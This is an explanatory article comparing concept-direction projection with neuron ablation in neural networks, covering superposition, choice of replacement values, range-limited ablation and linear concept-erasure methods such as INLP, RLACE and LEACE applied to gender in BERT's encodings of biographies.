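# Projecting out a concept direction compared with switching off neurons in neural networks

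## Hidden states, concept directions and the two operations

A neural network computes its answer in layers, each of which turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, called a hidden state. An image classifier computes one hidden state per layer for each picture, while a language model computes one per layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each number in the list is a coordinate, which many papers call a neuron, unit or node. Hidden states carry information that nobody programmed in, such as the sentiment of a film review or the gender of the person a biography describes. Researchers sometimes want to remove one such piece of information, either to learn whether the network relies on it or to stop it from influencing a decision.

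Two edits to the hidden state aim to remove a concept. Projection treats the concept as a direction in the space of hidden states and subtracts the part of the state that lies along it. Coordinate ablation fixes the coordinates that seem to carry the concept at a set value, usually zero. The two are nearly the same algebraically, since coordinate ablation is projection with the directions restricted to the coordinate axes. That restriction determines how much of the concept the edit removes and how much other information it removes too.

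In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, experimenters usually edit the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Each token starts as a vector called its embedding. Attention blocks move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks process each token separately. Both read from the stream through linear maps and add their outputs back to it, so at any layer the stream is the embedding plus everything earlier blocks have added. The stream has a few hundred coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a block adds stays there until a later block cancels it, so an edit at one layer reaches all the layers after it. Later layers can also add the concept back after it has been removed.

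### Learning a concept direction

A concept direction is a vector c of length 1 along which hidden states differ depending on whether the concept is present. The dot product c·h, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results, gives the component of a hidden state h along c.

Researchers commonly learn such directions from labelled examples in three ways. The difference of class means is the average state of examples with the concept minus the average state of examples without it. A linear probe is a classifier that scores a state by a weighted sum of its coordinates, and its weights, scaled to length 1, form the direction. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of states, or a set of differences between matched pairs, varies most. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) points out that PCA does not determine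 the direction's sign. Pushing a model towards a concept requires choosing the correct sign, but removing the concept does not, because subtracting the component along c is the same edit as subtracting the component along −c.

The methods sometimes agree. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, compared sentiment directions in the first layer of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They measured similarity by the cosine, which is the dot product for unit vectors and equals 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The mean difference had a cosine of 0.99 with the probe direction and 0.95 with the PCA direction. A random direction had a cosine of less than 0.03 with any of the learned directions. They concluded that all the methods were noisy approximations of one direction.

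That does not hold for every concept. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models rank conflicting instructions, also found that each of three methods separated its two classes cleanly. But the mean difference had an average absolute cosine of only 0.07 with the logistic probe and 0.02 with a version of itself adjusted for covariance. A concept may therefore have several nearly perpendicular directions, and projecting out one of them barely affects the others.

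*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) explains why this can happen. The classifier that best separates two classes with the same bell-shaped scatter has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ. Here Δμ is the difference between the class means, and Σ is the covariance within the classes, a matrix that describes how widely examples of the same class scatter in each direction. The classifier gives less weight to directions in which the examples scatter widely, even where the means differ a good deal.

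If two coordinates have Δμ = (1, 1) and within-class variances of 1 and 4, the best probe points along (1, 0.25). Projecting out that direction leaves 51% of the length of the mean difference, which a new probe can find. Projecting out Δμ instead makes the two class means coincide.

Sadeghi and Becker compared the best probes for a concept with the directions that worked best when added to the state, in three instruction-tuned models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best directions to add lay closer to the mean difference than the best probes did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The study did not test removing directions, so for projection it only suggests that the best probe for a concept may not be the direction that matters most to the network's behaviour.

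A learned direction is also an estimate from a finite sample. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) split the examples in half and compared the directions learned from each half. For English texts in one model, read at the last token, the cosine between the two directions was 0.86 for mean differences and 0.52 for probe weights. For Yoruba texts the cosines were 0.11 and −0.02, and projecting out a direction that unstable is hardly different from projecting out a random one.

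With matched pairs, PCA on the differences and the mean difference are closely related. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) explains that the average of the pairwise differences is exactly the difference of class means, and that PCA without centring converges on it when the classes lie far apart. Over 102 combinations of concept and model, the mean difference scored only 0.007 higher on a detection measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Centring matters because it subtracts the average of the differences, which is the mean difference itself.

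Some concepts need more than one direction. Occupation, for example, with 28 possible values, has 28 class means, which can differ from one another in up to 27 independent directions. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for concepts with many values, includes a method that stacks the pairwise differences between class means in a matrix and keeps the leading directions of its singular value decomposition. These directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, as projection requires.

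### The two operators

Put k concept directions side by side as the columns of a matrix U, each of length 1 and at right angles to the rest (orthonormal, for short). Projection replaces the state h by

h′ = h − UUᵀh.

In h′ = h − UUᵀh, Uᵀh lists the k components of h along the concept directions, and multiplying by U turns that list back into a vector, which is then subtracted from h. With a single direction c, this is h′ = h − (c·h)c. The result has a component of exactly zero along every column of U, and applying the operation again changes nothing. The part of h at right angles to the columns stays the same. Of all states with no component along the columns of U, h′ is the nearest to h.

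In coordinate ablation, the columns of U are coordinate axes, vectors with a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere. UUᵀ is then a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each chosen coordinate, and h − UUᵀh is h with those coordinates set to zero. Subtracting UUᵀ(h − m) instead, where m is the mean state, sets them to their average values. Projection can also be centred on the mean, which makes a difference when the mean state has a large component along the concept. Oblique projection removes the same directions but moves the state at an angle to them, to keep correlated information.

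Directions learned separately are rarely at right angles, and the formula fails unless one orthonormalises them first. If c₁ and c₂ have cosine ρ, subtracting both components as measured in the original state removes the part they share twice. This leaves a component along c₁ equal to −ρ times the old component along c₂, so the concept is still in the state with its sign reversed. The Gram–Schmidt procedure corrects this by subtracting from c₂ its component along c₁, rescaling the remainder to length 1, and using the result as the second column. Projecting out c₁ and then the original c₂ is not enough, because the second subtraction puts back some of c₁.

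The two operations also differ in how they respond to a change of axes. If we rotate every hidden state and concept direction by the same matrix R, projection gives the old result rotated by R, so it is the same edit in new coordinates. Setting coordinate 7 to zero becomes a different edit, because coordinate 7 is now a different mixture of the old numbers. Coordinate ablation is therefore only as meaningful as the axes it relies on. Projection has a weaker dependence, on lengths and angles, since stretching the space along one axis can make perpendicular vectors no longer perpendicular.

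### An example with four coordinates

Let the hidden state be h = (3, 1, 2, 2) and the concept direction c = (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0). The component of h along c is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3. Projecting out c subtracts 3c = (2.4, 1.8, 0, 0) from h and leaves (0.6, −0.8, 2, 2).

We can see what else each edit changes by looking at a second direction, u = (0.6, −0.8, 0, 0), which is perpendicular to c. The state has a component of 1 along u, and this direction might well represent an unrelated concept.

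| Edit | Result | Component along c | Component along u | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 2, 2) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Project out c | (0.6, −0.8, 2, 2) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Zero coordinates 1 and 2 | (0, 0, 2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |
| Zero coordinate 1 only | (0, 1, 2, 2) | 0.6 | −0.8 | 3 |

Zeroing both coordinates removes the concept as thoroughly as projection does, but it also removes the component along u. Zeroing only the first coordinate, which has the larger weight in c, reduces the component along c from 3 to 0.6 and changes the component along u from 1 to −0.8. This edit is the same size as the projection, which removes all of the component along c and leaves the component along u unchanged.

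If the concept direction were (1, 0, 0, 0), projecting it out would be the same as zeroing the first coordinate. The two operations also match when the concept spans the whole plane of the first two coordinates. Suppose a second learned direction for the concept is (1, 0, 0, 0), whose cosine with c is 0.8. Gram–Schmidt turns that vector into u, and projecting out both c and u gives (0, 0, 2, 2), the same result as zeroing the first two coordinates.

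Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, make the general point that, in a causal model, an intervention that fixes whole variables cannot isolate a quantity spread across several overlapping sets of variables. In the table, c and u are two such quantities, both encoded in the first two coordinates.

### Superposition

A space with four coordinates has at most four directions at right angles to each other, but a network may need to represent far more concepts than it has coordinates. It can store the extra concepts on directions that are not all perpendicular, which is called superposition.

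Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in networks small enough to draw. They trained a network to pass five input features through a bottleneck of two coordinates and varied how often each feature was zero. When the features were nearly always active, the network gave the two most important ones a direction each, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When features were zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in a pentagon. Features that are rarely active together seldom interfere with each other, and an activation function can filter out some of the interference that remains. Large hidden states have room for even more features, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. *Toy Models of Superposition*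 leaves open whether real networks resemble the toy ones in other respects.

Under superposition, concept directions overlap, so projecting out c also weakens concepts whose directions are not orthogonal to it. Suppose another concept has unit direction d, with a cosine of 0.5 to c. Projecting out c turns d into d − 0.5c, which has length √(1 − 0.25), or 87% of the original. A later layer that reads along d picks up only 75% of the original signal, because the vector has also tilted away from d. For a cosine of ρ, the remaining length is √(1 − ρ²) and the remaining signal is 1 − ρ². At a cosine of 0.1 the concept keeps more than 99% of its length, so the harm falls mainly on concepts whose directions lie close to c or its opposite.

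Projecting out the direction of one corner of the toy pentagon leaves its two neighbours with 95% of their length and the two far corners with 59%. All four then lie on a single line, whereas before they were spread across two dimensions. The opposite pairs are the more extreme toy case, because removing one feature removes its partner completely.

Projection also changes hidden states in which the concept is absent. A state that contains only d, at strength 1, has a component of 0.5 along c, and the projection subtracts it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) defines interference as this overlap, a nonzero dot product between two concept directions.

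Coordinate ablation also works poorly when a concept is spread across many coordinates. If a direction puts equal weight, up to sign, on each of 1,000 coordinates, zeroing 100 of them leaves 90% of the component along that direction and removes 10% of every other concept spread out in the same way. Removing the concept by this method requires zeroing nearly all the coordinates. The sentiment directions that Tigges and colleagues found were also spread across coordinates.

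### Where single neurons can carry meaning

Single neurons are worth studying because the choice of axes matters inside a feed-forward block. The block computes a longer list of numbers, typically with four times as many entries as the residual stream, and applies an activation function to each entry separately. A common one, the ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero, so it changes (1, −1) into (1, 0). If (1, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back returns (1, −1). Because the result depends on the axes, training can favor lining concepts up with them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis and stress that it encourages this alignment but doesn't guarantee it, because superposition works against it. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested the mechanism with activation functions built around other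 axes, and the hidden states clustered around those axes instead of the standard ones.

The residual stream has no activation function of its own, and blocks read from it and write to it through linear maps. Rotating the whole stream, and every map that touches it to match, would therefore leave the network's behavior unchanged. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) argues from this that a coordinate of the stream should be no more meaningful than a random direction.

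In practice the residual stream's axes do stand out a little. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a model of 200 million parameters and found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took on extreme values at a typical layer. If concepts lay along random directions, large values would spread over many coordinates and none would stand out. Yet when they replaced the normalisation step with one that has no preferred axes and then rotated the trained model, it performed practically as well as before, which suggests that the network did not need those axes.

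Earlier researchers suspected that some coordinates take extreme values because of Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update for each weight separately and so works in the axes in which the weights are stored. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison by training GPT-2 models with different algorithms. They measured kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for a bell curve and rises with the number and size of extreme values. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with the related algorithm RMSProp, and about 3 with plain gradient descent, which has no preferred axes. The same coordinates stood out whatever the input, and Kaul and colleagues believe that they are by-products of training with no meaning of their own. This can make the results of coordinate ablation misleading, because zeroing an outlier is a drastic edit whatever concept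 is being studied, and a large drop in performance afterwards is therefore weak evidence about the concept.

Outliers apart, the stream's coordinates seem to carry slightly more meaning than random directions. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this in 12 language models. They matched each coordinate of one model with the best-correlated coordinate of another, checked the match on held-out sentences, then repeated the exercise with randomly rotated axes. The average correlation fell only from 0.27 to 0.25, but it fell in all 12 pairs. Single coordinates also tracked linguistic features such as grammaticality and emotional tone slightly better than randomly rotated axes did. However, the best rotation the researchers could find did much better than the original axes, both at tracking features and at matching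 coordinates between models.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026), a mathematical account of why separately trained networks come to resemble one another, places privileged axes in the feed-forward and attention branches but not in the residual stream. The small effect that de Varda and colleagues measured contradicts this claim if it is read strictly, but hardly changes the practical conclusion that switching off neurons is easier to justify inside a feed-forward block than in the stream.

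### Questions for each case

Projection guarantees only that the hidden state has no component along the removed directions. The concept may survive along other directions, in combinations that a linear probe cannot read, or at other tokens. When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction from a model classifying film reviews, accuracy above chance fell by 76%, and nearly half of the loss came from the hidden states at commas. Editing only the emotive words would have missed the sentiment information at the commas.

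Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, use probes trained on separate data to measure both how fully an edit removes a concept and how much else it changes. Completeness is 1 when the probe for the target concept can only guess after the edit, and selectivity is 1 when the probes for other concepts give the same answers as before. If a probe for singular or plural still puts 90% probability on "plural" after the removal, completeness is 0.2. In BERT, a language model from 2018, they found a trade-off between the two scores, and methods that erased a concept did much worse overall than those that swapped its value for another. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but only for methods that swap values.

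If behaviour changes after a removal, the network may have been using the concept, or it may have been using something else that the edit damaged. A random control applies the same edit to a random direction, or to the same number of random coordinates, to show how much disruption an edit of that size causes by itself. If behaviour doesn't change, the network may still be using a second copy of the concept.

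The removal may not last, because later blocks can rebuild the concept from whatever traces remain, and further training can restore it. A new probe trained on the edited states is a stricter test of removal than one trained before the edit, and a test at the network's output is stricter still.

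## Switching off individual neurons

The simplest form of coordinate ablation is to hold one neuron's output at a fixed value and measure how much worse the network performs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, did this in three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer one for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). A convolutional network slides each of its filters over the image, producing a grid of results called a feature map. Morcos and colleagues switched off each feature map as a single unit.

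### Reliance on single units

One study tested how much a network depends on individual units by putting the units in random order, setting the first to zero, then the first two, and so on, and measuring accuracy at each step. If accuracy falls early, the network relies heavily on single units. The study used 10 random orders so that the result would not depend on which units came first.

Networks that had memorised their training data were the most fragile. Morcos and colleagues produced such networks by shuffling some of the training labels, so the network could fit those images only by memorising each one. As more units were switched off, these networks lost accuracy on the training images faster than networks trained on true labels. They also lost more accuracy when random noise was added to all units at once, so the difference was not limited to the directions of individual units.

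Shuffled labels are artificial, so the team also trained 200 networks with the same design on the ordinary CIFAR-10 data. The five that generalised best to new images withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. Across another 192 networks with varied training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images.

Dropout, a training technique that switches off random units at every step, does not remove this reliance. Networks trained with dropout on shuffled labels tolerated ablation only up to roughly the fraction of units that dropout had removed, and then failed quickly. Morcos and colleagues suggest that such a network keeps just enough copies of its information to withstand dropout during training. These copies can make an ablated neuron look less important than it is.

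### Selectivity and importance

Researchers often pick neurons to ablate by looking for those that respond to one class. Morcos and colleagues measured this with a selectivity index, (a − b)/(a + b), where a is a unit's average activity for the class that activates it most and b is its average activity for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores 0.5, and a unit active only for dogs scores 1.

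A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. The rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablating the unit was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where more selective units tended to matter less, mostly because of the early layers. In the ImageNet network, ablating selective feature maps did no more harm than ablating unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units might mislead researchers about how a network works, and that such units might even harm performance.

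They measured damage by the loss over all classes, which can conceal severe damage to a few classes. If ablating one unit cuts accuracy on a single ImageNet class from 80% to 30%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) examined classes separately and found that removing one unit often did serious damage to a few of them, and that selectivity predicted this damage reasonably well. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, reports a weaker relationship. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the largest drop in any one class was only about 0.22 in magnitude, and many highly selective units were unimportant.

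*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablating a unit can hurt a class other than the one the unit prefers, and gains in other classes can offset the loss. It adds that ablation only tests a finished network, so it cannot show whether the network needed selective units to learn the task. A neuron that responds to a concept is therefore a candidate for ablation, but only ablating it and measuring the effects on the target and on everything else separately can show whether it was a good one.

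### Choosing the replacement value

Fixing a neuron's output at any constant makes it independent of the input, but different constants affect later layers differently. Morcos and colleagues found that, in CIFAR-10 networks, setting feature maps to zero did significantly less harm than setting them to their mean, so they used zero throughout. They did not explain the difference. One plausible reason is that their networks used ReLU, which outputs exactly zero for many inputs. A unit that is 0 for nine images in ten and 10 for the tenth has a mean of 1, which it never outputs.

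In transformers, by contrast, zero is often the worse replacement value. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) ablated attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and found that setting them to zero was so disruptive that more components had to be left intact for the model to keep performing well. Zeroing a component also removes whatever it adds to the residual stream on every input, which later layers may depend on. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that zero is typically outside the range of values that occurred during training.

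*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that replacing a value with its mean over some reference inputs deletes what varies among those inputs and keeps what they share. If all the reference texts are film reviews, the edit keeps the information that the text is a film review. The mean can also preserve information about a single input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) took means separately for each token position, so at the last position of the longest prompt, the mean is that prompt's own value.

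Other options include the neuron's most common value, which *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes, and a value taken from a different input, known as resampling. The choice of replacement value can determine the result. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the components that seemed responsible for a prediction and replaced everything else. The prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. When only those components were replaced instead, the results varied by just seven points across the replacement values.

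### Ablating a neuron only within a range

When a neuron responds to several concepts, switching it off to remove one can also disrupt the others. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) compared the 30% of GPT-2's coordinates that responded most strongly to positive film reviews with the 30% that responded most strongly to negative ones. The two sets overlapped by more than 60%.

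Haider and colleagues observed that a shared neuron often takes different values for different concepts. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, mid-range values of coordinate 1525 occurred with news about microchips, while higher values occurred with technology stories with a business side, such as subscription plans. So they set a coordinate to zero only when its value was within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean over examples of the target concept. If a coordinate averages 2 on sports news with a standard deviation of 0.4, values between 1 and 3 become zero and a value of 4 stays as it is.

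They tested the edit on topic classification with AG News (four topics) and DBPedia (14 topics), using the residual stream at the second-to-last layer. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after they ablated the coordinates most active for one class (half of them in BERT and GPT-2, 30% in Llama).

| Model and dataset | Target class, whole neuron | Target class, range only | Other classes, whole neuron | Other classes, range only |
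|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | −27 | −26 | +1 | +1 |
| GPT-2, AG News | −87 | −85 | −16 | −6 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | −81 | −78 | −15 | −2 |
| Llama, AG News | −93 | −94 | −66 | −48 |
| Llama, DBPedia | −99 | −99 | −91 | −66 |

Ablating whole neurons and ablating them only within the range affect the target class about equally, because nearly all of its values fall inside the range. The range limit leaves other classes' values unchanged when they fall outside it, which avoids most of the collateral damage in GPT-2. It also reduced the harm to ordinary text prediction in Llama. Ablating whole neurons for AG News raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on Wikipedia from 7.0 to 12.8, while ablating with the range limit raised it to 8.0.

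However, Llama's other topics still lost 48 and 66 points. The ranges overlap too much. On AG News, two classes' values on a Llama neuron overlapped by more than half in 56% of comparisons. Shrinking values instead of zeroing them, with the most shrinkage near the concept's mean, cut the average loss for the other DBPedia topics to 19 points. But the target class then lost only 69 points instead of 99, the trade-off between completeness and selectivity that Canby and colleagues described.

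In the Llama experiments, too, neither zero nor the mean was the better replacement value on every measure. On AG News, with the same model and share of neurons, setting whole neurons to their average value on Wikipedia raised perplexity on ordinary text by about 22, compared with 6 for zeroing. But using the mean did less damage to unrelated topics, which lost 38 points, compared with 66 for zeroing.

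### Neurons that distinguish word senses

In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) studied neurons inside the feed-forward blocks, where the activation function makes single neurons more likely to be meaningful. They argue that researchers overestimate how many neurons mix unrelated concepts. A neuron active for both a river bank and a bank that lends money may be responding to the word "bank". In nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sentences that used the same word with different meanings produced more similar activations than sentences that expressed the same meaning in different words.

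For each of several hundred words with two senses, Ait Hou and Hwa compared every neuron's average activation in the two sets of sentences and divided the difference by the neuron's standard deviation. They classed neurons with a result above 2 as sense-selective, which was fewer than 1% of neurons in the smaller models, and active neurons with a result below 0.5 as sense-blind. They then switched off sense-selective neurons at the ambiguous word by setting them to their mean values, in all layers at once, and compared the effect with switching off equal numbers of sense-blind and random neurons. The table shows how this changed GPT-2's perplexity, averaged over 53 words.

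| Measure | Random neurons | Sense-blind neurons | Neurons selective for sense A | Neurons selective for sense B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change on sense A | −0.64 | −0.07 | +0.55 | +0.10 |
| Change on sense B | −0.32 | +0.17 | −0.10 | +2.62 |
| Specificity | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 2.52 |

Specificity is the difference between the perplexity changes on the two senses. Ait Hou and Hwa report that ablating sense-selective neurons was 6.6 times more specific than ablating sense-blind ones. This matches the average specificity for the two selective groups (0.66 for sense A and 2.52 for sense B) divided by the 0.24 for sense-blind neurons. Most of the effect comes from sense B. For sense A the ratio is under 3, and ablating random neurons changed perplexity on sense A by more (−0.64) than ablating the neurons selective for it did (+0.55). GPT-2's accuracy at telling the senses apart, normally 73%,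 fell by 8 points without the sense-selective neurons and by less than 1 point without the sense-blind ones, which supports the main finding.

Ablating sense-selective neurons has less effect, relative to controls, in larger models. In models of up to 345 million parameters, it shifted the model's predictions 3 to 5 times as much as ablating either control group. At 12 to 13 billion parameters the ratio was 1.2 to 2.1, and Ait Hou and Hwa did not run the ablations on the 70-billion-parameter model. The shifts were small in absolute terms at every size tested. Sense information is also present well outside the selective neurons, since a linear probe on random neurons in GPT-2 identified the sense 69% of the time.

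Neuron ablation remains attractive because it edits an identifiable part of the network, so anyone can repeat the edit exactly, look up which inputs activate that part and check what value replaced it. A learned direction mixes hundreds or thousands of coordinates and shifts with the examples used to estimate it. But when concepts share neurons, as superposition predicts, ablation can remove too much or too little. Zeroing 30% of Llama's coordinates nearly wiped out performance on unrelated topics. Zeroing half of BERT's coordinates lowered its accuracy on the target DBPedia topic by only 3 points, although its confidence in the right answer fell by 79 points.

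### A test of projection at one layer

Haider and colleagues also tried projection on Llama and AG News, projecting out a topic's direction only at layer 14, in the middle of the network. Accuracy on the target topic fell to zero, but accuracy on the other topics also fell by 92 to 100 points. Perplexity rose from about 7 to between 900 and 1,100, and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 0.53 to little above chance. Range-limited ablation raised perplexity by less than 1 in the same comparison.

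This shows that projecting out a direction at a single layer can wreck a language model. It is weak evidence that projection usually does so, because the test covered one model, one dataset and one layer, with no random control. The damage was also nearly the same for all four topics, which suggests a cause that has little to do with any particular topic. Subtracting twice the difference between the class means at layer 14, without projecting anything out, raised perplexity by only 0.9 to 1.4. Since the model tolerated this moderate shift, the projection may have removed a much larger component that the hidden states of all topics shared.

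The choice of layer matters for neuron ablation too. When Haider and colleagues ablated whole neurons in GPT-2 to remove one emotion, the other emotions lost 74 to 83 points at the sixth of the 12 layers and an average of 6 points at the last. A fair comparison of the two operations would test each at several layers. Projecting at every layer changes the input to each later block, so its effect can't be predicted from the Llama result and needs a separate test.

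## Removing gender from BERT's encoding of biographies

The projection that broke Llama took place in the middle of the network, so it affected every later layer. A simpler test edits the final hidden state, which only a linear classifier uses. Since 2020, researchers have run this test by removing gender from BERT's encoding of a biography, then checking how well a classifier can still predict the person's profession.

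The data come from *Bias in Bios* (2019), for which De-Arteaga and colleagues collected about 399,000 short biographies from the web and labelled each with a binary gender and one of 28 professions. The experimenters run each biography through BERT and take the last layer's 768-coordinate hidden state at a special token placed before the text. A logistic regression classifier predicts the profession from this state, while BERT's weights stay fixed.

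Such classifiers treat men and women differently, and the experimenters measure this as a gap in true-positive rates. The true-positive rate for nurses is the share of nurses whom the classifier recognises as nurses. If it recognises 80% of female nurses and 60% of male nurses, the gap is 0.20. To get one number for all 28 professions, the experimenters square the gaps, average them and take the square root, so that gaps in opposite directions do not cancel out.

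### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It first trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the hidden states, then projects the direction of the classifier's weights out of every state, so that the classifier gives every biography the same score. A second classifier, trained on the edited states, usually finds some gender information that the first one missed, so INLP projects out its direction as well. This repeats until a new classifier can do no better than always guessing the more common gender. Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so together the steps amount to one orthogonal projection.

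For BERT's encoding of the biographies, the team trained 300 classifiers one after another. The edit lowered profession accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2% and the gap in true-positive rates between men and women from 0.184 to 0.095. It also lowered the correlation between a profession's gap and how many women worked in it from 0.883 to 0.470.

Removing learned directions hid gender much better than removing hand-picked ones. In a test on word vectors (one fixed list of numbers per word), Ravfogel and colleagues removed ten directions defined by pairs such as "he" and "she". A linear classifier could still tell male-associated from female-associated words 81% of the time. After ten rounds of INLP, which learns the directions it removes, accuracy was 54%. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. Two years later, three of the same researchers helped to overturn that claim.

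### Why one probe's direction is not enough

INLP needs many rounds because the best probe for gender usually points in a different direction from the mean difference Δμ. In linear discriminant analysis, a textbook method for separating classes, the probe weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the covariance within the classes. Each round therefore leaves part of Δμ that the next probe can detect.

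Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, prove that for linear regression, the direction INLP removes first generally differs from the one direction whose removal leaves regression unable to predict gender better than a constant guess. Let X be a matrix with one centred hidden state per row and y the list of gender labels. INLP first removes the direction of the best regression weights, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. The direction that needs to be removed is Xᵀy, the covariance between state and label.

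A linear classifier predicted gender from BERT's original states for the biographies with 99.3% accuracy, and still did so with 99.0% accuracy after one round of INLP.

### Adversarial erasure

The 2022 paper's alternative, relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE), trains the projection and the classifier by alternating small updates to each. Updates to the classifier reduce its error in predicting gender from the projected states, while updates to the projection increase that error. The projection may remove only a fixed number of directions.

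The average of two projection matrices is usually not a projection matrix, which makes the set of projections awkward to search. RLACE therefore searches a larger set that includes the averages, and after each step it moves the matrix back to the nearest member of that set. On word vectors, the final matrix was close to a true projection.

The table shows the results for BERT's encodings of the biographies. Ravfogel and colleagues first reduced the states to 300 dimensions with PCA, and they retrained the profession classifier after each edit. Always guessing the more common gender is correct 53.5% of the time.

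| Edit | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gap in true-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| RLACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| RLACE, 100 directions | 52.8% | 77.3% | 0.102 |

Removing one well-chosen direction hides gender from linear classifiers as well as removing a hundred directions chosen by INLP does, and it lowers profession accuracy by 0.2 points instead of 7. The 2020 study therefore used hundreds of directions because of its method, not because of how BERT stores gender.

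The profession classifier's gender gap stayed at roughly 70% or more of its original size after every edit, even when accuracy at predicting gender fell to chance. The contrast was sharper in a BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, where removing one RLACE direction cut gender accuracy from 97% to 55% but the gap only from 0.123 to 0.117. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that the link between how accurately gender can be predicted and how unequally the classifier treats people is not clear-cut.

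They also tried to train BERT itself so that an adversary could not predict gender from its encodings. The adversary's accuracy fell close to chance during training, yet a new classifier trained afterwards recovered gender more than 99% of the time. The accuracy of a probe used in the erasure is evidently a poor measure of whether the erasure worked.

### When a linear classifier can only guess

RLACE finds a good direction by search. In *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved what condition such a direction has to meet and derived a formula for the smallest edit that meets it.

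Suppose a concept has several classes. Class i makes up a share pᵢ of the examples and has mean state μᵢ, and the overall mean is μ. A linear classifier computes one score per class from a state h, as Ah + b, and training minimises a loss that is convex in the scores, such as cross-entropy. The theorem is that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess if and only if every μᵢ equals μ.

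One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Within class i, the average loss is therefore at least the loss at the average score, Aμᵢ + b. If all the class means are equal, this score is Aμ + b for every class, where μ is the shared mean. The classifier then does no better than one that outputs Aμ + b for every state.

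The other half starts from the best constant guess under cross-entropy, which gives each class a probability equal to its share pᵢ. At that point, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to row i of A is −pᵢ(μᵢ − μ). If some class mean μᵢ differs from μ, this gradient is not zero, and moving row i slightly in the direction μᵢ − μ lowers the loss, so a linear classifier can do better than any constant guess.

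The theorem applies to losses but not to accuracy. Suppose every man has the value 0 on some feature, while a quarter of women have −3 and the rest have 1. Both means are 0, so training with cross-entropy yields a constant guess. Yet a cut-off at 0.5 would classify all the men and three quarters of the women correctly. Such a classifier can therefore exist even when the means are equal, although ordinary training would not produce it.

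The condition on the means translates directly into a condition on the edit. Let zᵢ be 1 for examples in class i and 0 for all others. Then

Cov(h, zᵢ) = E[h zᵢ] − E[h]E[zᵢ] = pᵢμᵢ − pᵢμ = pᵢ(μᵢ − μ),

so the class means are equal exactly when the state has zero covariance with every label. Collect these covariances as the columns of a matrix Σₕ𝓏. An edit h′ = Ph + b turns the covariance into PΣₕ𝓏, because multiplying the state by P multiplies its covariance with the labels by P, and adding a constant has no effect. The edit hides the concept from linear classifiers if and only if PΣₕ𝓏 = 0.

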